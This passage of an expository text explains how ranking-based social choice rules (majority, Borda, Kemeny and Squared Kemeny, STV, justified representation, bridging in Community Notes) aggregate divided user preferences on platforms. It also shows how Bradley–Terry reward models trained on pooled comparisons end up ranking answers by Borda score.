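Many platforms know the order in which users rank items but not how strongly they prefer one to another. On the example page, 60 A users rank P above R above Q, and 40 B users rank Q above R above P. These rankings place R second for everyone but don't show that it is a good second choice. Rules that use only orders don't need a common scale, but each must violate at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

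### Pairwise majority and its cycles

Pairwise majority compares two items at a time and ranks the one that more users prefer above the other. On the example page, P beats R, P beats Q and R beats Q, each by 60 to 40. The shared ranking is P-R-Q, which is group A's ranking, and it would be the same if the B users had not voted.

Any majority has this effect, however narrow, whereas when the platform knew the utilities, P ranked first only if group A had more than two-thirds of the weight. The choice between counting people and counting data therefore matters more when the groups are close in size. If group A made up 45% of the users and supplied 55% of the data, an average of utilities would put R first by either count. Pairwise majority would put Q first if the platform counted people and P first if it counted data.

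Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as the section on common scales showed. Suppose the page has three groups instead: 40 users rank the items P-R-Q, 35 rank them R-Q-P and 25 rank them Q-P-R. Then 65 users prefer P to R, 75 prefer R to Q, and 60 prefer Q to P. A platform that replaces its top item whenever most users prefer another item would go from P to Q to R and back to P. Social choice theorists call such a cycle of majority preferences a Condorcet cycle.

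### The Borda score

The Borda score gives an item one point for every other item that a user ranks below it. P gets two points from each A user and none from the B users, for a total of 120. R gets one point from every user, for a total of 100, and Q gets 80. Dividing each total by the number of comparisons the item takes part in gives success rates of 0.60 for P, 0.50 for R and 0.40 for Q, so P comes first again. Scores can't form a cycle. In the three-group case, R comes first with 110 points, followed by P with 105 and Q with 85.

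Borda treats every step down a ranking as equally large. With three items, a second choice counts half as much as a first choice, so R gets 0.50 when its true average is 0.66. In the earlier variant where R is worth 0.1 to everybody, R still gets 0.50.

The size of the steps also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the page adds R2, a slightly worse copy of R that everyone ranks directly below it. Every user now ranks R above two items, so R scores 200, while P scores 180. R moves into first place, although 60 users still prefer P to R. Here the copy helps the item with the highest average utility, but the supplier of any item could try the same thing.

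*Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses Borda scores to shortlist items for groups. Its system predicts similarly high ratings for many items, so ranks separate them more clearly than the ratings do. However, a difference in rank caused by prediction error counts as much as a real one. Reward models trained on pooled comparisons can also end up ranking items by Borda score, as the section on learning the objective explains.

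### Kemeny's rule and the squared version

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed measuring the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently, now known as the swap distance. What is now called Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to all users' rankings. With three items there are six candidates:

| Shared ranking | Distance to each A user | Distance to each B user | Total distance | Total squared distance |
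|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-Q | 0 | 3 | **120** | 360 |
| R-P-Q | 1 | 2 | 140 | **220** |
| P-Q-R | 1 | 2 | 140 | **220** |
| R-Q-P | 2 | 1 | 160 | 280 |
| Q-P-R | 2 | 1 | 160 | 280 |
| Q-R-P | 3 | 0 | 180 | 540 |

Kemeny's rule picks P-R-Q, as pairwise majority does. It also gives a ranking when majorities form a cycle. In the three-group case it again returns P-R-Q, which contradicts only the smallest of the three majorities, the 60 users who prefer Q to P.

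Kemeny also suggested squaring the distances before adding them up. Later researchers mostly ignored this version, partly because it doesn't follow majorities. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) argue in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* that this property makes it useful.

Squaring the distances gives large disagreements more weight. Changing P-R-Q by one pair towards the B users' ranking, for example by putting R above P, raises each A user's squared distance from 0 to 1, which adds 60 to the total. It also lowers each B user's from 9 to 4, which subtracts 200. Under Kemeny's original rule, the same swap makes the total worse, because the ranking then agrees with 60 users on one fewer pair and with only 40 on one more. A second swap would add 180 for the A users and subtract only 120 for the B users, so the squared total is lowest after one swap.

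For a list of numbers, squaring the distances turns the median into the mean. The median has the smallest total distance to the numbers, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance. A's and B's rankings disagree on 3 pairs, so if A's is at 0, B's is at 3. The median of the 100 users is then 0 and their mean is 1.2. No ranking is 1.2 pairs away from A's, so the rule picks the nearest whole number, which is 1. R-P-Q and P-Q-R are both at that distance, so they tie.

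With more items, the Squared Kemeny ranking follows the weights more closely. Lederer and colleagues took six hotels in New Haven from a booking site and ranked them by price and by guests' scores. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 10 pairs of hotels. When price had 70% of the weight, the Squared Kemeny ranking matched the price ranking on 7 of those pairs and the score ranking on 3. Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking unchanged whenever price has more than 50% of the weight.

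### The axiom behind the squared rule

Lederer and colleagues turn this behaviour into an axiom, 2-Rankings-Proportionality. Suppose users report only two different rankings, which disagree on *d* pairs. The output must match each ranking on its share of those pairs, rounded to the nearest whole number, and must keep the order of every pair on which the two agree. On the example page, group A's share is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 pairs and group B's is 1.2, which round to 2 and 1.

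They prove that the Squared Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with three others:

- **Neutrality:** renaming the items changes nothing except the names in the output.
- **Reinforcement:** if two populations would each choose a certain ranking, so does the combined population. If there are ties, it chooses exactly the rankings that both would have accepted.
- **Continuity:** a population that is large enough compared with another can determine the result.

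Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that neutrality and reinforcement lead to Kemeny's original rule when the third requirement is to follow pairwise majorities. Accepting the shared axioms therefore leaves a choice between majority rule and proportional influence.

The squared rule divides disputed pairs between groups roughly in proportion to their weights, including implicit ones. If a platform counts interactions instead of people, and group A produces 70% of the logged interactions, group A gets about 70% of the disputed pairs. On the example page, group A still gets two of the three pairs, because 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 rounds to 2. Group B keeps its one pair until its weight falls below one sixth.

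### What a group of a given size can count on

Real users report many different rankings, and the guarantees are then weaker. For a group with a share α of the total weight, Lederer and colleagues prove that the output disagrees with its members, on average, on at most this fraction of all pairs:

√(1 / (4α))

There is also an error term, which becomes negligible for long lists. The limit is about 65% of pairs for a group with 60% of the weight and 79% for a group with 40%. It provides no guarantee for a group with 25% or less.

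The proof starts from a ranking chosen at random, which disagrees with any user on about half of the pairs, so its squared distance is about a quarter of the maximum. The Squared Kemeny ranking minimizes the average squared distance, so its average is no larger. In the worst case, all of this distance comes from one group, and dividing a quarter by α gives that group's average squared distance. Taking the square root gives the limit.

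Even a group with all the weight is guaranteed agreement on only half of the pairs. No method can guarantee more, because half of the group's members may hold one ranking and the other half its exact reverse.

Under the Squared Kemeny rule, the combined ranking can disagree with a small group on every pair of items. In *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2025) constructs a case with five items, and so ten pairs, in which the Squared Kemeny ranking is the exact reverse of a ranking with 10% of the weight. A proportional share for that ranking would be agreement on one pair. In similar cases with more items, a ranking can be entitled to agreement on any number of pairs and still get none.

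Lederer's alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, guarantees every ranking its proportional share of pairs, rounded down. It gives each ranking a budget in proportion to its weight, which on the example page is 1.8 for group A and 1.2 for group B. It then fills the list from the top, choosing for each position the item with the highest Borda score when rankings are weighted by their remaining budgets. After each choice, it reduces the budgets of the rankings that favour the chosen item. P comes first and uses up group A's budget. Only group B's ranking then counts, so Q comes second and R last.

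Group B gets its one pair, Q above R, but its users get no utility from this on a page with room for one item. R-P-Q also gives group B one pair, R above P, and raises each B user's utility from 0 to 0.6. The two rankings tie under the Squared Kemeny rule because it counts all pairs equally, regardless of their position in the list. A guarantee about pairs can even permit an absurd ranking. In another of Lederer's five-item examples, every user's ranking receives its guaranteed pairs, although the item that everyone ranks last comes second. *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024) considers guarantees for both pairs and the top places, and the next section covers those for the top places.

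A platform can also keep several rankings and rotate them. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to replace many users' rankings with a few representative ones, for example to train several reward models instead of one. It shows that no method can always preserve the users' split on every pair of items, but that this is possible when preferences are single-peaked, as they are on the example page. Five rankings are enough there, three copies of A's and two of B's. But if the page shows the top item of each in turn, A users get 0.60 on average and B users 0.40, and both would be better off with R. The rotation is perfectly proportional but misses this compromise because the rankings don't include how good R is for each group.

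### Simulated groups of 75% and 25%

Lederer and colleagues also compared the two Kemeny rules on simulated users. They placed 10 items at random in a square and drew 40 users from two clusters in opposite corners, 30 in one and 10 in the other. Each user ranked the items from nearest to farthest. They then looked for the point in the square whose ranking best matched each rule's output, and repeated the process 100 times. The points for Kemeny's rule fell inside the larger cluster, while those for the squared rule fell between the two clusters, closer to the larger one. When each cluster had 20 users, the points for both rules were roughly in the middle.

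The larger group doesn't always win under Kemeny's rule. In another simulation, 55% of the rankings varied around one order and 45% around its reverse. When the smaller group's rankings were much more alike than the larger group's, Kemeny's rule returned the smaller group's central ranking.

A ranking can also dominate without a majority of the weight. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities with 40% of the weight on income per person, 30% on air quality and 30% on sunshine. Kemeny's rule put the five richest cities first, in order of income, even though two of them, Dublin and Zurich, are among the five least sunny. The squared rule replaced those two with Toronto and Dubai in the top five.

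The Kemeny and Squared Kemeny rules are both hard to compute for long lists. Lederer and colleagues could compute Squared Kemeny reasonably quickly for up to about 80 items, so a feed would have to shortlist items first. Approximating it is risky because a ranking can have a squared total fairly close to the minimum and still lose the rule's proportionality. The Kemeny ranking's squared total is never more than twice the minimum, yet the Kemeny and Squared Kemeny rankings can agree on the order of just one pair of items.

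### One true order or divided influence

Following the majority is useful when there is a correct order and users' rankings are noisy estimates of it, as when reviewers rank posts by accuracy. In the Mallows model of this noise, each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order reduces its probability by the same factor. Under this model, Kemeny's rule finds the most likely true order. If each wrong pair halves the probability, the example page's rankings are about a million times more likely if the true order is P-R-Q than if it is R-P-Q.

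This reading doesn't fit the example page. Under the same model, an exact reversal of the true order should be the rarest ranking, reported by about 5 in 100 users, but 40 users report one. These users want something different from group A and aren't mistaken about its order, so a rule that treats their rankings as errors discards their preferences.

Lederer and colleagues recommend the squared rule for cases like this, including news feeds, product lists and friends choosing music. They also recommend it for hiring committees, which need a full ranking because the first candidate may decline. They concede that averaging the underlying numbers may work better when those numbers exist. Using rankings avoids having to put the numbers on a common scale, which helps most when the scale is doubtful, as it is with clicks.

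### How people judge rules for groups

Researchers have tested several simpler rules on people, though not Borda or Kemeny. The experiments concern group recommenders, which pick one item for people who will use it together. Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, ran two preregistered studies in which participants judged recommendations for invented groups of friends. In the first, 399 people saw four friends' ratings of three restaurants and the choice made by one of five rules:

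| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Rules that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Least misery (maximin) |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Highest sum; most ratings above 3; majority |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Most pleasure (highest single rating) |

Participants rated how fair the choice was, whether the group would agree on it and whether its members would be satisfied. Restaurant C came last on all three. Participants judged A fairer than B when the majority rule or the count of ratings above 3 had selected B, but not significantly fairer when the sum had selected B. Since B was the same restaurant each time, differences this small are probably not a reliable way to compare the rules.

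The second study, with 288 participants, used groups of five friends and ten restaurants. Each group had already visited the first three restaurants a rule chose, and participants judged the fourth. Barile and colleagues added a rule that lets members choose in turn, the only one of the six rules that works from each person's ranking alone. They also varied the type of group: similar tastes, entirely different tastes, one dissenter, or two opposing camps.

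No rule was best for every type of group. The highest-sum rule did best when everyone's tastes differed. The most-pleasure rule did worst in groups with a lone dissenter but was among the best when tastes were similar. In groups with two camps, which most resemble the example page, taking turns and the majority rule did best, and the highest-sum rule was among the worst. Barile and colleagues suggest that repeated choices can serve each camp in turn. Explaining the rule to participants made no difference in either study.

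Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, tested whether a language model could choose the rule for each group. They trained a small model on the judgments from the second study, had it rate each rule's recommendation five times, and used the recommendation with the highest average. A new set of 284 participants then judged the results on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
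|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most ratings above 3 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's lead over taking turns is small, only about 40 people judged each rule, and their ratings varied widely. Its clearest advantage was in groups with two camps, where participants found its choices significantly fairer than those of the highest-sum rule. The majority rule had done well in such groups in 2023 but was near the bottom overall this time. The evidence therefore supports adapting the rule to the group more strongly than it supports any particular order of the rules. Participants in both studies were also outsiders with nothing to lose from the choice.

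People may also care whether they can predict what a rule will do. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) gave 271 participants six tasks, such as working out a rule's next recommendation or spotting a wrong one. All the groups had one dissenter. Participants solved 72% of the tasks on average, and did better with least misery than with the count of ratings above 3. Neither a written explanation nor a chart improved their scores. They were right only about half the time when asked which change in the ratings would alter the recommendation. The Squared Kemeny rule, which compares every possible ranking of the items, would probably be even harder to predict.

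## Sharing the places of a list among groups

When no single item is a good compromise, recommending only one will disappoint somebody. A list of ten can include something for everyone, so the platform has to decide how many places each group gets.

Sorting by average score doesn't use this extra room. It scores each item separately, so the tenth place goes to the item with the tenth-highest average, even if the first nine already please the same people. Suppose the example page now has ten places, and 70 of its 100 users belong to group A. The candidates are ten items like P, each worth 1.0 to A users and 0 to B users, and ten like Q, with those values reversed. Every P item averages 0.70 and every Q item 0.30, so P items fill all ten places, as they would even if group A had only 51 users.

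| Ten-place list | Total utility to each A user | Total utility to each B user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten P items (sorted by average) | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Nine P, one Q | 9 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Seven P, three Q (in proportion) | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Ten R items, if the page has them | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |

The proportional list has a price of fairness of 17% (5.8 instead of 7.0). This figure holds only if a tenth favourite is worth as much as the first, which is doubtful for someone choosing one film to watch tonight. If each user needs only one good item, the sorted list satisfies 70% of users, and either mixture of P and Q satisfies everyone.

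Sharing places also limits the harm from implicit weights. With the original 60 A users and 40 B users, a proportional list has four Q items if the platform counts people and three if it counts interactions. Group B loses one place because of its lower activity, whereas sorting would give it no places whichever way the platform counts.

Lists of real people can be just as lopsided. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* ranked computer scientists using data from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. The paper's Borda-based lists included no women.

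### Single transferable vote

Single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses for parliamentary elections, fills several places from voters' rankings. A candidate needs a fixed number of votes, the Droop quota, to win a place. With *n* voters and *k* places, the quota is *n*/(*k* + 1), rounded down, plus one. The count repeats two steps until all the places are full:

- If a candidate reaches the quota, that candidate wins a place, and any surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices.
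- If nobody reaches it, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those votes pass on in the same way.

Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with 100 users, two places and a quota of 34. Items 1 and 2 belong to one category, items 3 and 4 to another, and item 5 is an extreme item that 78 users rank last.

| Item | First choices | After item 2 drops out | After item 1's surplus passes on | After item 3 drops out |
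|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | **39, wins** | | |
| 2 | 9 | | | |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | 24 | **44, wins** |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

A simple count of first choices would select items 1 and 5, because supporters of items 3 and 4 split their votes between the two. STV combines those votes by transferring them.

On the ten-place page the quota is 10, so the 70 A users win seven places and the 30 B users win three. This guarantee applies to places on the list, whereas the Squared Kemeny rule shares out pairs of items. But STV counts each vote only for the voter's highest remaining choice, so if ten R items were also available, it would still elect seven P and three Q, even though a page of ten R items would be just as good for A users and twice as good for B users.

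STV works best with complete rankings, which Chakraborty and colleagues had to predict. For the Norwegian news site, they converted each person's reading times into ratings from 1 to 5, adjusted for how long other people spent on the same story, and used collaborative filtering to predict the missing ratings. Most Twitter users posted too little for this, so the researchers inferred their interests from the accounts they followed. Someone who follows several experts on a subject probably cares about it, and a hashtag that many of those experts use is probably about that subject. To check the predictions, they had ten volunteers rank ten hashtags in each of 15 rounds. The predictions put about 85% of hashtag pairs in the same order as the volunteers did.

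The researchers then ran an election for each 15-minute period of July 2017, with 1,000 candidate hashtags and predicted ballots for 300,000 users. They counted a user as satisfied if the winners included one of that user's ten highest-ranked hashtags. STV satisfied more than 70% of users, while Twitter's actual trends satisfied fewer than half. Choosing hashtags by their raw number of uses produced winners that, on average, a quarter of users ranked in their bottom tenth, and STV selected almost none of these.

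However, a simple count of the predicted first choices did about as well on both measures, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving silent users a ballot, and transferring votes seems to add little. The same predictions were also used to measure satisfaction, so errors in them would make both methods look better than they are. The demographic results depend less on the predictions, because they are based on the people who actually used each hashtag. Under nearly all the other methods, women's share of a hashtag's users was well below their share of the population for over 40% of the selected hashtags. The same was true of men for about 15%. Under STV, the two percentages were almost equal.

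### Justified representation

Platforms more often know which items people liked than how they would rank them. Justified representation is a guarantee for this kind of data. Suppose *n* users each approve some items, and a list has *k* places. If at least *n*/*k* users all approve the same item, the list must include an item that at least one user in that group approves.

On the example page, *n*/*k* is 10, so the list of ten P items fails because it has nothing for the 30 B users. Nine P items and one Q item are enough to pass, and the price of fairness falls from 17% to 6%.

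Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, apply this guarantee to online comments. The platform chooses the comments with the highest total score, among all the sets that satisfy justified representation. The score can measure popularity, civility or anything else, and they prove how much of it the platform may have to give up:

- If the score ignores what users approve, as a program that rates civility from the text does, there is no limit short of losing all of it.
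- If comments that nobody approves score zero, the loss is at most 1 − 1/*k*, or 90% for ten places.
- If users form *g* groups, and each group has a comment that all its members approve, the loss is at most *g*/*k*. With two groups and ten places, this is 20%.

The last result holds because one such comment per group is enough to satisfy the guarantee, so the highest-scoring comments can fill the remaining places. Real groups are rarely unanimous, but Revel and colleagues derive a similar limit for groups whose members' rankings vary moderately around a common one.

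They tested the guarantee on Remesh discussions about campus protests. Remesh is a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. The discussions covered ten questions in two sessions of about 300 participants each. For each question, they selected eight comments using three different scores. The classifier in the last row is a Google program that rates the text of a comment for qualities such as respect and reasoning.

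| Score | Questions where the top eight already passed | Users with no comment they approve, before | The same, after | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 50% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 100% | 4% | 2% | 15% |

The 15% loss in the last row is misleading. The classifier's own lists always satisfied justified representation, so guaranteeing it should not have caused any loss. The loss comes from the researchers' fast approximate method, which first picks comments to cover as many users as possible, whether or not the original list needed correcting. A platform could avoid this loss by checking the original list first.

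In the other two rows, a small loss of score greatly reduced the number of people left out. Satisfying the guarantee took at most two of the eight comments. But each participant had voted on only a few comments, and Remesh predicted the other votes. The experiment also rearranged old comments without showing anyone the new lists, so it didn't test how readers would react.

Justified representation is a weak guarantee. If all of group B's users approve the same item, the group is entitled to only one place, however many users it has. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, test a stricter version called balanced justified representation, which assigns every user to one item on the list, with an equal number of users per item. For each place, their procedure picks the item approved by the most unassigned users and assigns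 *n*/*k* of those users to it. On the example page, each P item is assigned ten A users and each Q item ten B users, so the list has seven P items and three Q items.

Their formal definition is harder to satisfy than this procedure suggests. It requires that whenever *n*/*k* users all approve an item, at least one of them is assigned to that item. Taken literally, this would force all twenty P and Q items onto a list with ten places. The requirement makes more sense if at least one of these users only has to be assigned to some item they approve.

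Hafid and colleagues also propose a variant that avoids opinions with nearly the same supporters as one already chosen. On the two most divisive Remesh questions, this variant usually left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had two or three opinions. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random. With longer lists, no method was consistently best, and selecting opinions with different patterns of support sometimes beat both forms of justified representation. The results were similar on data from a British citizens' assembly.

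### Bridging and Community Notes

Proportional methods give each group its own places, while bridging favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The simplest version of bridging scores each item by its lowest approval rate in any group, which is maximin applied to groups. It fills the ten-place list with R items if both groups approve them, but if the page has only P and Q items, they all score zero.

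Bridging can therefore exclude things that large groups legitimately want. Revel and colleagues imagine a site for fans of two rival basketball teams, where the only posts with support from both sides are about a man who once played for both teams. In their experiment, a bridging score (second row of the table) left out almost as many people as popularity did.

Bridging has a stronger case when everyone sees the same text, such as a correction to a false post. X uses it for Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. Until February 2022, X displayed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. It now estimates which raters tend to disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model:

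predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall level is *μ*, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous a rater is. The rater and the note have positions *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ on a line between two camps. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful the note is regardless of the rater's camp, and X publishes a note mainly when *i*ₙ is high enough.

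Suppose *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, A raters are at +1 and B raters are at −1. A note that every A rater and no B rater finds helpful fits the model exactly with *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0. A note that everyone finds helpful has *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.5, above the threshold of 0.40. The first note's average rating would be 0.70 if 70 of 100 raters were A raters and 0.90 if 90 were, but its *i*ₙ would still be 0. The real calculation is less exact, partly because it pulls estimates based on few ratings towards zero.

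Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared notes from before and after the switch. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators gave later notes a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but with only 160 notes the difference was not statistically significant. The platform was also changing in other ways, so the study can't show that bridging caused any of these differences.

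*Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, from the University of Giessen, reports that published notes cut the later spread of misleading posts by 61.2% on average. The main weakness is that most notes never appear, and those that do are often late. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen in about the first 6 hours.

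Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of 2.33 million notes. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Some of the unpublished notes probably deserved to fail, but opposing camps can also fail to agree on an accurate note. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim that a candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Volunteers wrote fifty notes correcting it, and X displayed none of them because raters didn't agree.

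The system also has to infer the camps, and one line may not be enough to describe them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, clearly improved the model's predictions of ratings left out of its training. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model would not by itself publish more of them, because their *i*ₙ is low either way. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across only one divide, which would publish more notes, or across both, which would publish fewer.

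Small groups can also have too few raters to get a note published. Greek notes had a publication rate of 7.76%, with a median of 19 ratings each compared with 37 overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. A small minority of raters also supplies most of the ratings, so their disagreements may largely determine how the model separates the camps.

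### Fairness concerns as voters

A system called SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic) shares places across many personalised lists instead of within one. Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, represent each fairness concern by a program called an agent. One agent might promote loans to countries that lenders tend to overlook. When a user arrives, the system works in three steps:

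1. Each agent measures how well its items have done in recent lists and how much this user tends to like such items.
2. An allocation rule decides which agents take part. It can choose the one furthest from its target, hold a lottery that favours agents with a large shortfall and a receptive user, or include them all with different weights.
3. The recommender and the chosen agents each rank or score the candidate items, and a voting rule combines the results into the user's list.

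Because the targets apply across lists, an agent for older films can have most of its influence on people who already enjoy them. Choosing only the agent furthest from its target loses this advantage. In a simulation where different kinds of users arrived in turn, one agent with a difficult target kept being chosen even while the visitors were better suited to the other agent's items. When every agent was included, each had so little weight that the recommender outvoted them under rules that compare items in pairs.

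Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, gave three agents different kinds of target. For films, the first agent's target was to have a film with a woman writer or director in one of the top two places. The second's was for non-English films to do as well as English ones, and the third's was for films from before 1990 to make up a quarter of all recommendations. The best method added a fixed bonus to the scores of each agent's items. On film ratings, it almost reached all three targets. On data from the lending site Kiva, overall fairness exceeded 0.9 out of 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda, which uses only the order of the items, improved fairness least.

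The researchers chose these targets as illustrations, without consulting the people affected. Like the Lorenz methods for creators, the methods in both studies protect groups of items and their suppliers. Both studies leave fairness between groups of users to later work.

### The order of the places

People pay most attention to the top of a list, so a group's share of the attention can differ from its share of the places. Suppose attention is proportional to one divided by an item's position. If the three Q items come last in the ten-place list, group B has 30% of the places but only 11% of the attention. If they come second, fifth and ninth instead, group B gets 28% of the attention.

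That order also keeps the places a reader has seen close to proportional, wherever the reader stops. Justified representation doesn't require this, because it depends on which items are on the list, not their order. Hafid and colleagues' balanced method chooses a new set for each length, so its best five opinions may not all be among its best ten. A platform that wants the list to be fair at every stopping point has to require that separately.

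A proportional list can still have a poor first item. If ten equally large groups each have their own favourite and no interest in the other groups' favourites, the first item is worthless to 90% of users. On a phone that shows one item at a time, many of them may leave before reaching their favourite.

Putting a compromise item first can help. If the example page starts with one R item, followed by six P and three Q, each A user's total falls from 7.0 to 6.7, each B user's rises from 3.0 to 3.6, and everyone finds something reasonably good in first place. This list satisfies justified representation if both groups approve R, but STV would not produce it because R is nobody's first choice.

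## Learning the objective from pooled comparisons

Most platforms and AI developers have a large number of choices between two items, made by many people, but no complete ranking from any one person. Often they also have no record of who made which choice. The standard method fits one score per item to all of these choices, as if a single person had made them.

### Fitting one score to everyone's choices

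The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. If two items have scores *r*(x) and *r*(y), the chance that someone chooses x is

σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over all comparisons. In a reward model for a chat assistant, a neural network computes *r* from the text of an answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

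If people disagree, no set of scores matches all their choices, and the fit has to settle the conflict somehow. It does so by ranking items by Borda score, their average success against other items. The proof is short. Suppose every pair appears equally often and each item can have any score. At the best fit, a small change to *r*(x) no longer helps, and calculus turns this into a condition for each item x:

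Σ σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y)) = Σ *p*(x over y), summed over the other items y

Here *p*(x over y) is the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, so the right side is the number of wins x has, and the left side is the number the model predicts. Adding ½ to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of x with itself, turns the left side into *f*(*r*(x)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(z)) over all items z. Since *f* is the same for every item and always increases with *t*, an item with more wins must have a higher score.

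The result is much older than reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the condition on wins to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the choices came from a single set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the Borda result to reward models trained on people who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as the chooser's identity or, in datasets that mix helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the instruction the labeller was following.

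Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that it also favours answers in the order of their Borda scores.

### How the same utilities produce different winners

On the example page, suppose each user chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (*u*(x) − *u*(y))). The number β is the sharpness of their choices. When it is low, people often choose the item they like less, and when it is high, they almost never do. With 60 A users, 40 B users and every pair compared equally often, the average win rates against the other two items are:

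| Choice sharpness | P | R | Q | Top item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.516 | **0.538** | 0.446 | R |
| 10 | **0.586** | 0.517 | 0.397 | P |
| No randomness | **0.600** | 0.500 | 0.400 | P |

R has the highest average utility throughout, but the fitted scores put P first once the sharpness exceeds about 5.3.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as choice rates approach 100%. A B user prefers R to P by 0.6, and an A user prefers P to R by 0.3. At sharpness 1, B users choose R 64.6% of the time and A users choose P 57.4% of the time. Those rates are 14.6 and 7.4 points above an even split, so the B users' stronger preference counts for about twice as much, as it should. At sharpness 10, the rates are 99.8% and 95.3%, which barely reflect the difference in strength.

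Sharper choices therefore lower the share of the data that a group needs for its preferred option to win. At sharpness 1, P wins if A users supply more than about 67% of the comparisons, nearly the same threshold as with the true utilities. At sharpness 10, 53% is enough. A users make up 60% of the page's users in the example, so P would then win even if they were no more active than anyone else.

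Random choices reveal more about strength, but they take much longer to collect. At sharpness 1, the win rates of R and P differ by only two percentage points, so a platform would need thousands of comparisons to be confident of the order.

Small differences in score can also have large effects when the score is used for training. Developers usually train an assistant to raise the score without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *k* is the strength of the training. At sharpness 10, the fitted scores of P and R differ by only 0.19. Training multiplies the ratio of P's probability to R's by about 6.5 when *k* is 10, and by about 12,000 when *k* is 50.

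### Why anonymous choices can't reveal the average

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 25 of 100 users value answer V at 1.0 and answer W at 0, while the other 75 value W at 0.07 and V at 0. At sharpness 10, each answer wins about half of the comparisons, although V's average utility is 0.25 and W's is 0.05. If we swap the names of the two answers, W becomes the better one but the log looks the same, so no method can determine from the log which answer is better.

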